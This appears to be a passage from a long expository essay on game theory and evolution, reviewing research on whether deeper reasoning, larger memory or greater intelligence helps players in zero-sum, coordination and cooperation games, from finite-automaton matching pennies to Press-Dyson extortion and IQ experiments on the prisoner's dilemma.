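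In hide-and-seek, players who reasoned more steps ahead beat those who reasoned fewer, and level-4 players eventually took over the whole population. But their advantage was smaller against much lower levels than against level 3. A player who reasons more steps ahead has to consider more possibilities about its opponent, which makes its predictions less accurate. Since the game is zero-sum, a population of level-4 players wins no more on average than the level-0 players did.

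In the battle of the sexes, selection soon removed level 0, and then everything above level 2, leaving about a third of the population at level 1 and two-thirds at level 2. Being predictable does no harm when the other player wants to coordinate, so level-1 players did very well with deeper partners. They did badly with each other, so they didn't take over. Two level-2 players managed to coordinate because one came to mistake its partner for level 0 while the other mistook its partner for level 1, so they behaved like players of different depths. Reasoning beyond level 2 brought no further benefit.

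Devaine and colleagues didn't penalize players for deeper reasoning, so the biological demands of a more capable brain can't explain why it stopped. When they mixed the two games, levels 1 and 2 came to dominate once coordination was common enough, and longer games required less coordination for this to happen. Players who always used an equilibrium strategy never survived when they were added. The researchers capped reasoning at level 4, though, so the simulations can't show how far it would deepen in pure competition.

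### Paying to deceive

A cleverer player might mislead an opponent as well as predict their moves. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2015) models an extreme form of this. A player at a higher cognitive level sees exactly what a lower-level opponent wants, and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Each level reduces a player's payoff more than the level below it. Players at the same level see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

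We can see the effect in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, higher levels always beat lower ones, equals break even on average, and each level reduces a player's score by 0.5 per game. If everyone else is at level 0, a single level-1 player wins every game and nets 0.5, so level 1 spreads. Now suppose a quarter of the population is at each level from 0 to 3. A level-0 player loses to three-quarters of its opponents and averages −0.75. A level-3 player beats three-quarters of its opponents and earns 0.75, but loses 1.5 for its three levels, so it also averages −0.75. Levels 1 and 2 average −0.75 too. All four levels can coexist, but everyone is worse off than when the whole population was at level 0 and averaged 0.

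In most games, however, Heller and Mohlin found that a population can be stable only if every pair of players gets the best joint result available to them. Otherwise, a new type could spread by cooperating with its own kind while acting like everyone else towards outsiders. If the best joint result is also a strict equilibrium, the whole population can stay at the lowest cognitive level, with a strong preference for the action that produces that result. If it isn't an equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma, no population is stable.

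This hopeful conclusion depends on equals being able to see each other's preferences. When Heller and Mohlin removed that assumption, populations could remain stuck in equilibria that were bad for everyone.

### How errors compound

So far everyone has reasoned without mistakes. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, studied players who sometimes slip, using the centipede game. Two players take turns to "take" or "pass". Taking ends the game and gives the taker 80% of the pot. Passing doubles the pot and gives the other player a turn. With six turns, the payoffs are:

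| Game ends on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Nobody takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 25.6 |
| **Second player** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 6.4 |

The second player would do best to take on turn 6. Knowing this, the first player should take on turn 5, so the second should take on turn 4, and so on back to turn 1. In the model, a level-0 player simply aims for the largest payoff in the table, and each further level works one step further back:

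| Level | First player takes on turn | Second player takes on turn |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Never | 6 |
| **1** | 5 | 6 |
| **2** | 5 | 4 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 |
| **4** | 3 | 2 |
| **5** | 1 | 2 |

A player may draw the wrong conclusion at any step of reasoning. If the chance of error is 19% per step, a level-1 player avoids errors 81% of the time, a level-2 player 66% (0.81²), a level-3 player 53%, and a level-5 player 35%. If the chance is 6%, a level-2 player avoids errors 88% of the time and a level-5 player 73%. An error also affects every later step, so a player who misjudges what a level-1 opponent would do then finds the best response to the wrong move.

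Saponara and colleagues chose these two error rates because they best matched people's behaviour in two earlier experiments. They then simulated populations in which players tend to copy those who earn more, with nothing deducted from payoffs for the effort of reasoning. At the 19% rate, when players responded strongly to differences in payoff, level 1 took over completely. At the 6% rate, level 2 made up 60% to 68% of the population, levels 1 and 3 made up most of the rest, and levels 4 and 5 disappeared. When the error rate was much higher than 19%, reasoning did more harm than good and level 0 spread.

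A player's own errors can't be the whole explanation, because a type that always took at the first opportunity, and never made a mistake, also failed. Taking on turn 1 earns the first player 0.4. Waiting until turn 5 earns more unless the opponent takes on turn 2, which few opponents will do in a population of shallow, error-prone reasoners. Deep reasoning leads to the right move against perfect opponents, but those aren't the opponents a player actually meets. In an earlier model by Rand and Nowak, where players made no reasoning errors, the type that takes immediately did win under strong selection.

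The most successful reasoners also had a bias: when they made mistakes, they tended to take later than they had meant to. Such mistakes are less harmful in this game because the pot keeps doubling, and the bias was more successful in an eight-turn game than in a four-turn one. Saponara and colleagues compare it to wishful thinking, but they admit that a taste for risk could produce the same behaviour.

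### The advantage of learning badly

Errors can help the player who makes them. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) studied players who don't plan ahead but repeatedly compare what they earned with what the other strategy would have earned. A player switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much switching would raise the payoff and β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. At β = 0 the player picks either strategy with equal probability, and at very high values the player always picks the better one. One would expect more sensitivity to be better, although it is a much narrower ability than intelligence.

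In most prisoner's dilemmas, greater sensitivity benefits the individual, and sensitivity keeps increasing without limit. More sensitive players learn to defect more reliably, so they earn more than their opponents. The population's average payoff falls as they spread.

Many snowdrift games turn out differently. In one example, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. If only one player cooperates, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator 0.1. Suppose a noisy learner with β = 2 is the lone cooperator. Defecting would lower its payoff from 0.1 to 0, but it responds so weakly to payoffs that it still switches 45% of the time. Once both players are defecting, the opponent, with β = 16, would earn 0.1 instead of 0 by cooperating, and it switches 83% of the time when it gets the chance. The noisy learner is then the lone defector and earns 1.5. Switching back would lower its payoff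 to 1, a larger loss than before, so it does so only 27% of the time.

The noisy learner therefore spends more time in the position it prefers, without planning to. The careful learner loses out because it always adapts to the current situation. When sensitivity could evolve in this game, it rose from zero, because being completely unable to learn helps no player, but it stopped at about 5.6. A player with that sensitivity still chooses the worse of two options about 36% of the time when the better one has an advantage of 0.1.

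Couto and colleagues also found finite limits with four other learning rules and in games with three players, so the result doesn't depend on one way of modelling learning. As in the simulations by Devaine and by Saponara, players weren't penalised for being better.

In a stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt the stag together, but one who hunts it alone does worst, so careful learners usually settle for hares. A noisy learner sometimes hunts the stag by chance, and a careful partner notices that joining in would bring a higher payoff. In some stag hunts, the population split into one group that evolved to choose almost at random and another that became increasingly sensitive to payoffs, and average payoffs eventually rose.

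## Zero-sum games between players of unequal memory

In Devaine's simulations of hide-and-seek, players who reasoned further ahead won because they could work out the learning rules their opponents followed. But a weaker player can try to be hard to predict. Game theorists have therefore asked how much smarter a player must be "to effectively predict the moves of the other player", as Neyman puts it in *Learning and Competition with Finite Automata*. By this he means making the best reply in most rounds, whatever the payoffs are.

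Whether greater intelligence confers an advantage depends on how we measure it, and the most precise results concern memory. In a simple zero-sum game that lasts forever, a player with moderately more memory than the opponent gains almost nothing, while a player with exponentially more wins nearly everything.

### Machines that play matching pennies

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which two players simultaneously show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point to the other if they don't. In equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability and break even on average.

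A finite automaton is a player with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and a rule picks the next state from the current one and the opponent's latest move. The machine remembers nothing else, so its number of states measures its memory. This three-state machine ignores its opponent and repeats heads, heads, tails forever:

| State | Shows | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Heads | 2 |
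| **2** | Heads | 3 |
| **3** | Tails | 1 |

A matcher with the same three states wins every round, but no matcher with two states can. A two-state matcher would need one state for playing heads and one for playing tails. It would have to stay in its heads state after the first heads and leave it after the second. But it is in the same state and has seen the same move both times, so it must either stay both times or leave both times.

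Having more states doesn't guarantee success. A two-state machine that copies its opponent's last move loses every round after the first to a one-state matcher that always shows heads.

*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) examines how the larger machine's advantage changes as both machines grow. Players choose their machines before the game, possibly at random and without seeing each other's choice, and the machines then play deterministically. If the smaller machine has *n* states and the larger has a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰, the advantage disappears in the limit, and in matching pennies both players break even. If the larger machine has exponentially more states, it can hold the smaller one to the payoff that machine could guarantee if it always had to show its move first, which in matching pennies means losing every round.

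### Hiding in a loop of coin tosses

The player with less memory can protect itself by tossing a coin *n* times before the game and building a machine that repeats the results forever. Neyman gives a short proof of this in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*.

Suppose the loop has 1,000 tosses and the matcher has a million states. The matcher's state at the start of the loop determines how it will guess the next 1,000 tosses, so it has at most a million ways of guessing. Any single way is right about half the time, and the chance that it is right at least 60% of the time is at most about two in a billion. The chance that at least one of them reaches 60% is therefore at most about a million times that, or 0.2%.

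In general, the chance that a matcher with *m* states can guess more than a share ½ + ε of the tosses is at most *m* × e^(−2ε²*n*). This limit grows in proportion to *m* but shrinks exponentially as the loop length *n* increases. With a loop of 10,000 tosses and a matcher of 100 million states, the chance of guessing more than 54% is at most about one in a million. The matcher has *n*² states in both examples, but its possible winnings fall as the machines grow.

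The only benefit of a moderate advantage in memory is that the larger machine no longer needs to keep its choice secret. Neyman shows that a sufficiently larger machine could announce a single fixed loop in advance and still roughly break even, because its opponent has too few states to follow it. For this, the larger machine's size has to grow faster than *m* log *m*, where *m* is now the size of the smaller one, which is far less than an exponential gap.

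### What it takes to find the loop

To beat the smaller machine, a matcher must identify it among an enormous number of possible machines. In Ben-Porath's 1991 version of the article, the matcher contains a separate part for beating each possible opponent. It plays until the opponent's moves reveal which machine it faces, then switches to the part for that machine. This always works, but against a machine with 20 states the design allows for about 5 × 10⁶⁰ states.

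Neyman's survey describes a much smaller matcher that relies on guessing. It contains many blocks of *n* random guesses and moves to the next block whenever a guess is wrong. Suppose the opponent has 20 states and the matcher guesses right 20 times in a row. With only 20 states, the opponent must by then have returned to an earlier one, and it will repeat itself from there if the matcher does too. The matcher has a one in 20 chance of guessing where the repetition began. If it guesses correctly, it repeats the same sequence of guesses and wins every round from then on.

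Each block therefore has a one in 20 × 2²⁰ chance of succeeding, or about one in 21 million. A matcher with five times that many blocks, about 105 million, has a better than 99% chance of finding the loop. At 20 states per block, it needs about 2.1 billion states.

Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, located the threshold more exactly. Against a machine with *k* states, a matcher needs about 2^*k* states. If it has 2.001^*k*, the smaller machine's average payoff approaches −1 as both grow. If it has 1.999^*k*, the smaller machine does only slightly better than −1, so there is no sudden jump at 2^*k*. They left open how well a matcher does with far fewer states than 2^*k* but still exponentially more than *k*, such as 1.5^*k*.

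The threshold also depends on the number of moves. In rock-paper-scissors, it is about 3^*k*, because the smaller machine has three moves to choose from. For 20 states, that is about 3.5 billion, compared with about a million in a game with two moves.

Odds and evens is matching pennies played with fingers. In *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, Makarov (2020) sought a stronger result, a single matcher that beats every *n*-state machine in all but finitely many rounds. He proved that such a matcher exists whose number of states is 2^*n* times a polynomial in *n*, and that none can have many fewer than 2^*n* states. He later noted that others had already proved his main results in a more general form.

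About 2^*n* states are necessary because a matcher that is already winning every round needs a different state for every sequence it may have to predict. Its state determines its move, the opponent's move must be the same, and together these determine its next state, so each state can lead to only one endless sequence of wins. A 20-state machine can repeat any sequence of 20 moves, and 1,047,540 of these are not just a shorter sequence repeated.

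For an opponent with 20 states, the results compare as follows:

| | States |
|---|---|
| Minimum for beating every such opponent | 1,047,540 |
| Neyman's guessing design, with a better than 99% chance against any one opponent | About 2 billion |
| Enough to beat every such opponent, by Makarov's result | About a million, multiplied by a polynomial factor |
| Enough to beat every such opponent, by Ben-Porath's formula | About 5 × 10⁶⁰ |

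Hiding therefore takes far fewer states than finding, because each state the smaller machine adds roughly doubles the number the matcher needs. If large machines like these competed for offspring, a mutant with a few extra states would win almost nothing from its rivals, so selection would hardly favour the first steps towards a memory big enough to win.

### A million states is only 20 bits

The gap is less demanding than it can seem when measured in states. A computer memory of 20 bits, each either 0 or 1, has 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. A matcher with that many states has just enough memory to record 20 coin tosses, far less than a pocket calculator has. The 20-state machine needs fewer than five bits to keep its place in the loop.

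However, the memory needed to beat the smaller player soon becomes impractical. A machine with 40 bits has about a trillion states, and beating it would take about a trillion bits, or roughly 140 gigabytes. No computer that anyone could build would have enough memory to beat a machine with 100 bits. But this measure understates what the smaller player needs, because it counts only the memory a machine uses while playing and leaves out its instructions, which may have to include a loop of a trillion random moves.

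Time matters as well as memory. Neyman's guessing matcher would typically need about 42 million rounds to find the loop of a 20-state opponent, or about 16 months at one round a second, and it would only break even until then. It is slow partly because it is small. Neyman and Spencer cite a proof that a player with unlimited memory can win nearly everything once the number of rounds is much larger than *k* log *k*. But their own result doesn't show how long a matcher near the threshold needs, and a contest between animals may last only a few rounds.

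### Secrets and the Red Queen

When one player knows something the other wants to find out, a longer memory can be useful even if it is not exponentially longer than the opponent's. Robson (2003) analysed a repeated zero-sum game of this kind in *The Evolution of Rationality and the Red Queen*.

One player stays in the game throughout and knows the state of the world, which determines the payoffs. It faces a succession of opponents who can only infer the state from the informed player's past moves. All players remember a limited number of rounds and sometimes make mistakes. Robson (2001) explains that the arms race arises when the informed player does best by revealing part of what it knows.

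For example, suppose an animal knows which side of a valley has more fruit, and rivals watch where it goes each day. If it always went to the better side, its rivals would follow. If it went to each side equally often, its knowledge would be useless. If it goes to the better side 60% of the time, a rival who remembers one trip and follows it will choose the better side 60% of the time, while one who remembers 25 trips and goes to the side the animal visited most often will choose the better side about 85% of the time.

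Once all the rivals remember 25 trips, the informed animal has to reveal less through its choices. Suppose it now goes to the better side only 52% of the time. A rival that remembers 25 trips is then right about 58% of the time, and it would have to remember 625 trips to be right about 84% of the time again. A much longer memory still gives about as large an advantage as before.

These numbers are only an illustration, but Robson proved that in any equilibrium of his game, a sufficiently longer memory brings an advantage that does not shrink as the starting level of memory rises. He also found less selection pressure to remove small mistakes than to lengthen memory. In a 2005 article, he suggested that an arms race within our own species may well have driven the evolution of high intelligence.

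Greater memory helps in Robson's game because of private information. Lehrer proved in 1988 that in ordinary repeated zero-sum games, a player who remembers more rounds than its opponent gains nothing in the limit unless it remembers exponentially more. In those games, a player can learn little about the next move from past ones if the opponent has randomised well. In Robson's game, every past move is a weak clue to the same hidden fact, so remembering more of them helps. However, his result requires "sufficiently greater" memory, so it doesn't guarantee that every small increase in memory helps.

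A large memory can give a player private information. *Signal decoding with help of finite automata* (2019) considers games in which both players see the same coded signal about the payoffs. If one player's machine is much larger than the other's, it may be able to decode the signal while the smaller one can't, so only the player with the larger machine knows which game they are playing.

A player with little memory can partly compensate by using it carefully. In *Learning with bounded memory in games*, Monte (2014) studied an uninformed player with a fixed number of memory states. In equilibrium, this player sometimes ignores new evidence when its memory is in an intermediate state. Monte interprets this as a way of testing the opponent, though an observer might take it for slow learning.

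### Known moves and new ones

Ben-Porath's theorem concerns the memory needed to carry out a strategy, and he deliberately leaves out the difficulty of choosing one. His players can consider every machine up to their size limit. He suggests we might think of them as people of unlimited ability who have to play through limited devices, so even the smaller machine could have a brilliant designer. A less intelligent player might well choose a bad machine, which a modest advantage could be enough to beat.

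The theorem also assumes that the machines can't toss coins during the game. Neyman calls the theory of these zero-sum games "trivial" if the machines can, because a one-state machine that tosses a fair coin every round breaks even against any opponent, including one with unlimited memory. A player with a real coin is therefore safer than the theorem implies. But people who try to be random without a coin tend to fall into patterns, like the participants in the American University experiment who switched sides after winning, and an opponent can exploit those patterns without an exponentially larger memory.

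A more serious limitation is that the game never changes. Both players know all the moves from the start, so the larger machine can use its memory only to predict. In Robalino and Robson's model, understanding others gave a lasting advantage because new situations kept arising. The theorem also doesn't cover games that are not zero-sum, in which having less memory can help a player.

Randomising guarantees a player only the equilibrium payoff of the game being played. In matching pennies that payoff is zero, but only because both players have equally good moves. If the matcher discovered a third move that beat both heads and tails, it could win every round, however unpredictably the other player chose. Unpredictability would likewise do little to protect a chimpanzee from a human with a gun.

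## Cooperation games in which clever players can lose

In a zero-sum game, extra ability may not help a player, but it can't make them worse off. Seeman (2013) proved a general version of this in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*. In a zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. If a faster computer raises a player's payoff in every outcome, the old strategy still guarantees at least as much as before, so the upgrade can't hurt the player.

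This reasoning fails when players can also gain from each other. How well a player does then depends on how others choose to treat them, and others may treat a clever player worse than a dull one.

### Smart players whom nobody trusts

The computer engineer Wei Dai described a cooperation game in which clever players can lose, in an example known as "Smart Losers". He offered it as another possible reason, besides the known drawbacks of big brains, why people aren't all much smarter.

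In his example, a large group plays a prisoner's dilemma over and over, with new random partners every round:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −10, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −10 | 0, 0 |

Everyone starts with a good reputation and loses it by defecting against somebody who has one. Players cooperate with partners who have a good reputation and defect against the rest. In the first version of the game, everyone learns the outcome of every match. Dai then supposes that a random half of the outcomes stay secret, and that the group is so large that a player will probably never again meet someone who defected against them.

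Cooperation can survive this. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 points instead of 2. Half the time the outcome becomes public, and the defector then gets 0 instead of 2 in every later round. Defecting therefore gains 1 point immediately but loses an expected 1 point per later round, so it leaves a player worse off on average if players expect more than one later round.

Now suppose the choice of which outcomes stay secret only looks random, and some smart players can see the pattern. Everyone knows which players are smart. A smart player does best to defect whenever the outcome will stay secret. If normal players cooperate anyway, a smart player gets 2 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 2.5. The normal partner gets 2 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −4.

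Normal players can instead distrust every smart player from the start, and then a normal player and a smart player each get 0 when they meet. Let *s* be the share of smart players. Normal players earn 2 from each other, so they average 2(1 − *s*). Two smart players cooperate only when the outcome will become public, so they earn 1 on average from each other. Smart players therefore average at most *s* overall. They do worse than normal players when *s* is less than 2(1 − *s*), that is, when they make up less than two-thirds of the group.

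| | Normal players' average | Smart players' average |
|---|---|---|
| **No smart players** | 2 | |
| **10% smart, tolerated** | 1.4 | 2.35 |
| **10% smart, shunned** | 1.8 | 0.1 at most |

The smart players may not even get 0.1 points per round. When they are so rare, a smart player who publicly cheats another gains 1 point and loses only 0.1 points in each later round, so smart players can't trust each other unless they expect more than ten later rounds.

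Normal players gain as a group from shunning the smart, and each also has a reason to do so alone. Suppose everyone else tolerates the smart players. A normal player who defects against one gets 0 instead of −10 if the outcome stays secret, and 3 instead of 2 if it becomes public, an average gain of 5.5. The damage to the player's reputation loses them at most 1 point per later round. So if players expect, say, three later rounds, normal players can cooperate with each other but not with the smart. If they expect a great many, tolerating the smart can also be an equilibrium, and then the smart players do better than the normal ones.

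If players had offspring in proportion to their points, a few smart mutants in a population that shunned them would die out. But if smart players somehow came to make up more than two-thirds of the population, they would take over, and everyone would then average 1 point instead of 2.

### Hiding intelligence

One objection is that being smart hurts a player in this example only if others know about it. A player who was secretly smart would earn 2.5 from every normal partner. If such games had mattered much in evolution, we would expect people to have many adaptations for hiding their intelligence.

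Dai replied that our ancestors lived in tribes with a lot of gossip, so to hide their intelligence they would have had to act dumb almost all the time and give up most of its benefits. But somebody who wants to cheat in secret needs to act dumb only in public. Gossip also weakens Dai's case, because a tribe that talks enough to expose its clever members will probably expose much of their cheating too, leaving them few secret rounds to exploit. Seeman cites a theorem of Neyman's that new information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff if the others don't know the player has it, which also favours the objection.

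Another objection is that very smart players would foresee the problem and resolve to cooperate even in secret, so that others could trust them. Dai answered that evolution would undo this, since a mutant who cheated in secret would have more offspring than the honest smart players. I think this reply works, as long as normal players can't tell the mutants from the honest smart players.

The result also depends on the size of the losses. If a cheated player lost only 1 point instead of 10, a normal player would average 0.5 with a smart partner and would have a reason to tolerate one. Dai's smart players can also use their intelligence only to cheat. With the original payoffs, a smart player who was also a brilliant hunter would have to bring each normal partner more than 4 extra points a round, twice what ordinary cooperation earns, for the partner to gain by tolerating the cheating. We don't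 know whether our ancestors often played games like this, and Dai himself posed it as a question.

Being known as the best can be dangerous even when nobody cheats. Suppose three people fight a duel in rounds, all firing at once, until at most one is left. Ann always hits, Ben hits 80% of the time and Cat hits half the time. Each aims at the better shot of the other two, so Ann fires at Ben while Ben and Cat fire at Ann. Ben always dies in the first round, and Ann survives it only 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5). Nobody fires at Cat in that round, and she wins the duel 90% of the time, while Ann wins 5%. None of them would do better by changing targets.

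### The power of being unable to swerve

The economist Thomas Schelling made a more general version of this idea famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A player can gain by giving up an option, provided the opponent knows about it. The usual example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

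Seeman builds a game of chicken in which one player is too weak to swerve. Two players each receive a large number and can either factor it, meaning find the smaller numbers that multiply to give it, or refuse. Their payoffs are:

| | Other factors | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Factor** | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **Refuse** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

If both players have computers that can factor the number, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player factors and the other refuses. In the third, each factors with probability 11/13 and averages 1 point. But if player 1's computer is too old to factor the number, player 2 has to do it, and the only equilibrium gives player 1 the full 3 points. If player 1 then accepts a free modern computer, the two equilibria in which player 1 gets only 1 point return.

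The upgrade doesn't necessarily do harm, because the old equilibrium still exists. However, Seeman gives another game in which an improvement always hurts. Subsidising one of a player's moves lowers their payoff in the only equilibrium from 3 to 0, because the opponent can now count on them making that move.

Seeman also gives an example in which two students work on ten homework questions. They must solve the questions in order, and each one solved is worth 1 point to both of them. Every question takes the able student 0.1 points of effort. The first seven take the weaker student the same effort, but the last three take 1.1 points each, more than they are worth. The able student can't expect the weaker one to get past question seven, so in the only equilibrium the able student does all ten and nets 9, while the weaker student does nothing and gets 10. If the weaker student became equally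 able, there would be a second equilibrium in which that student did all the work. Seeman argues that this can discourage weak students from improving and lead some people to pretend to be less able than they are.

But weakness is useful only while it is rare. When two players with old computers meet in the factoring game, each loses 10 points. Suppose a share *w* of the population has old computers and everyone can tell who does. Players with old computers average 3(1 − *w*) − 10*w*, or 3 − 13*w*, points. If players with modern computers average 1 point against everyone, as in the third equilibrium, the two types do equally well when *w* is 2/13, or about 15%. Selection would therefore keep some weak players in the population but not make everyone weak.

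### Blackmail by a small machine

*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) shows that limited players can exploit much more capable ones in repeated games, which Gilboa and Samet called "the tyranny of the weak". One player must use a finite automaton, the kind of machine that played matching pennies in the previous section, while the other has no limits on memory or reasoning. They proved that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other against every machine the weaker player might use. In effect, the unlimited player works out which machine it faces and then plays the best reply. But the weaker player can anticipate this and pick a machine against which the best reply is to give in.

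For example, take the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. This machine needs only five states:

| State | Plays | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Cooperate | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| **2** | Defect | Go to 1 | Go to 3 |
| **3** | Defect | Go to 4 | Stay |
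| **4** | Defect | Go to 5 | Stay |
| **5** | Defect | Go to 1 | Stay |

An opponent who always cooperates gets 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, averaging 1.5. One who defects in state 1 gets 5 but must then accept three rounds of 0 before the machine cooperates again, averaging 1.25. One who always defects averages 1. The best reply is therefore to always cooperate, even though the machine defects every other round. The machine then averages 4 and its highly intelligent opponent 1.5, although two players of equal ability might have settled on 3 each.

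Gilboa and Samet also found that blackmail doesn't work in zero-sum games, where the unlimited player can hold any machine down to the payoff the machine could guarantee for itself. A blackmailer must offer the victim a better payoff than resisting would bring, and in a zero-sum game it can only do that by lowering its own.

The result requires the machine to be connected, meaning that the opponent can always lead it from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that this excludes "vengeful" machines, which punish one early move forever. Against such a machine, the unlimited player might ruin its chances before learning what it faces. They removed the condition by judging the unlimited player only on how well it does after a period of learning.

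But learning can take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that defects until its opponent plays one particular sequence of moves. If the machine has 21 states, the sequence can be 20 moves long, and finding it may take more than a million rounds. For matching pennies, they found a method whose learning time grows far more slowly with the size of the machine, because a machine playing that game can't reward or punish its opponent.

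An animal rarely has a million rounds to study a rival, so in practice the weak can only exploit the strong with demands that are easy to discover, such as a toddler screaming until it gets a biscuit.

### Extorting an opponent that adapts

A clever player can use commitment too. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, showed how one player can enforce an unfair split, whatever the other does. The extorter looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it. With the payoffs just used, this rule gives the extorter three times the opponent's gain over mutual defection:

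| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 22/26 |
| **Only the extorter cooperated** | 13/26 |
| **Only the opponent cooperated** | 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 |

To see why it works, let *a* be the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, *b* the share in which only the extorter does, and *c* the share in which only the opponent does. Over a long game, the extorter has to stop cooperating as often as it starts again. It stops after 4/26 of the rounds in which both cooperate and 13/26 of those in which only it does, and it starts again after 7/26 of those in which only the opponent does. So 4*a* + 13*b* = 7*c*.

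Mutual defection pays 1, so the extorter's gain over it is 2*a* − *b* + 4*c* and the opponent's is 2*a* + 4*b* − *c*. Three times the opponent's gain minus the extorter's gain is 4*a* + 13*b* − 7*c*, which we have just seen is zero. The extorter's gain is therefore three times the opponent's. The opponent's behaviour can change *a*, *b* and *c*, but not this relation.

| How often the opponent cooperates | Opponent's average | Extorter's average |
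|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 1 | 1 |
| **Half the time** | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| **Always** | 1.91 | 3.73 |

An opponent that simply adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will learn to cooperate more and more, giving the extorter a higher score than mutual cooperation would. Press and Dyson argue that only a player with a theory of mind, who realises what the extorter is doing, can do better. Such a player can refuse to cooperate until the extorter offers fairer terms.

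The extorter needs intelligence only to choose the rule, since following it takes a memory of one round. In an essay for Inference (2021), Press points out that a clever victim may be wrong to hold out for a deal, because the extorter may have set the rule and left. Refusing then only hurts the victim. Dyson used to joke that the winning strategy was to go to lunch. The extorter's power, like the small machine's, comes from not responding to protests. A longer memory doesn't help the victim either, because the extorter reacts only to the previous round.

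Extortion also does badly once it spreads. In a comment on Press and Dyson's article, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that players who use a successful strategy come to meet each other more often. Two extorters who each demand three times the other's gain can satisfy both demands only if neither gains anything, so they get 1 each.

Suppose half the population uses the rule above and half always cooperates. Extorters get 3.73 from cooperators and 1 from each other, an average of 2.36. Cooperators get 1.91 from extorters and 3 from each other, an average of 2.45. Extorters outscore cooperators in every match between them but earn less on average. They do better than cooperators only while they make up less than four-ninths of the population. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, extorters eventually get 1, while tit-for-tat players can earn 3 from each other.

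Later research found that extortionate strategies were not stable and could not invade a population to any significant degree, according to Inference. Dyson drew a similar lesson from a computer tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran, in which an extortionate strategy won many matches but scored low, while a generous one won few and scored high. Because selection acts on the score, a player who cares only about beating each opponent could be clever enough to win every match and still leave few descendants. In Heller and Mohlin's model of deception, outwitting others could spread even though everyone ended up worse off.

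### Groups sorted by test score

In experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, people with higher intelligence scores generally cooperated more. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) reports an experiment that sorted people into groups by intelligence. Only the higher-scoring groups reached full cooperation.

The same researchers repeated the experiment in Germany and added mixed groups. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave 214 participants a test of abstract reasoning and invited them back on another day. They sorted 108 of them by score, with 54 in higher-scoring groups and 54 in lower-scoring ones, and put the other 106 in mixed groups. Nobody was told how the groups had been formed. The payoffs per round were:

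| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **Defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

Participants played with up to 42 partners, one after another. After each round, a pair had a 75% chance of playing another, so they could always expect three more on average. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 2 points immediately, but could lose 23 points in each later round if the partner stopped cooperating, or about 69 in total. These payoffs strongly rewarded players who looked ahead.

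Test scores didn't predict who would cooperate in the very first round, but differences appeared as people learned. In the higher-scoring groups, almost everyone soon opened with cooperation, while the lower-scoring groups improved more slowly and never reached that level. Over the first 20 partnerships, the higher-scoring groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often than the mixed groups, and the lower-scoring groups about 22 points less often. After that, the higher-scoring and mixed groups no longer differed significantly, but the lower-scoring groups still cooperated about 22 points less often. Constant defection best described just over 40% of their play at the start and just over 20% later.

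Mixing people therefore raised cooperation overall. Over the first 20 partnerships, mixed groups averaged about 6 points more cooperation than the two kinds of sorted group combined. People with lower scores earned more in mixed groups than among themselves, while people with higher scores earned less. The higher scorers were also less likely in mixed groups to cooperate again after a partner had defected against them. This harsher response is bad for the higher scorers in the short run, but it may have helped the others learn that defecting would lower their earnings.

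Proto and colleagues attribute the difference to mistakes. A player who follows a conditional strategy has to remember what happened, work out what it implies and press the right button. In their model, forgiving strategies do well when such errors are rare. As errors become more common, harsher strategies do better, and constant defection gains the most. People with lower scores did make more errors, but a score 20 IQ points lower went with only about 1 percentage point more errors in keeping track of the game and 2 more in choosing a move. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap directly. However, people cooperated more after meeting partners who cooperated, so a group that began by cooperating slightly less could have fallen further behind.

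These participants didn't know their partners' scores, whereas everyone in Dai's example knows who is smart. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people do know. Its 100 participants played a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. In half of the design, players saw their own test score and roughly what their partner had scored.

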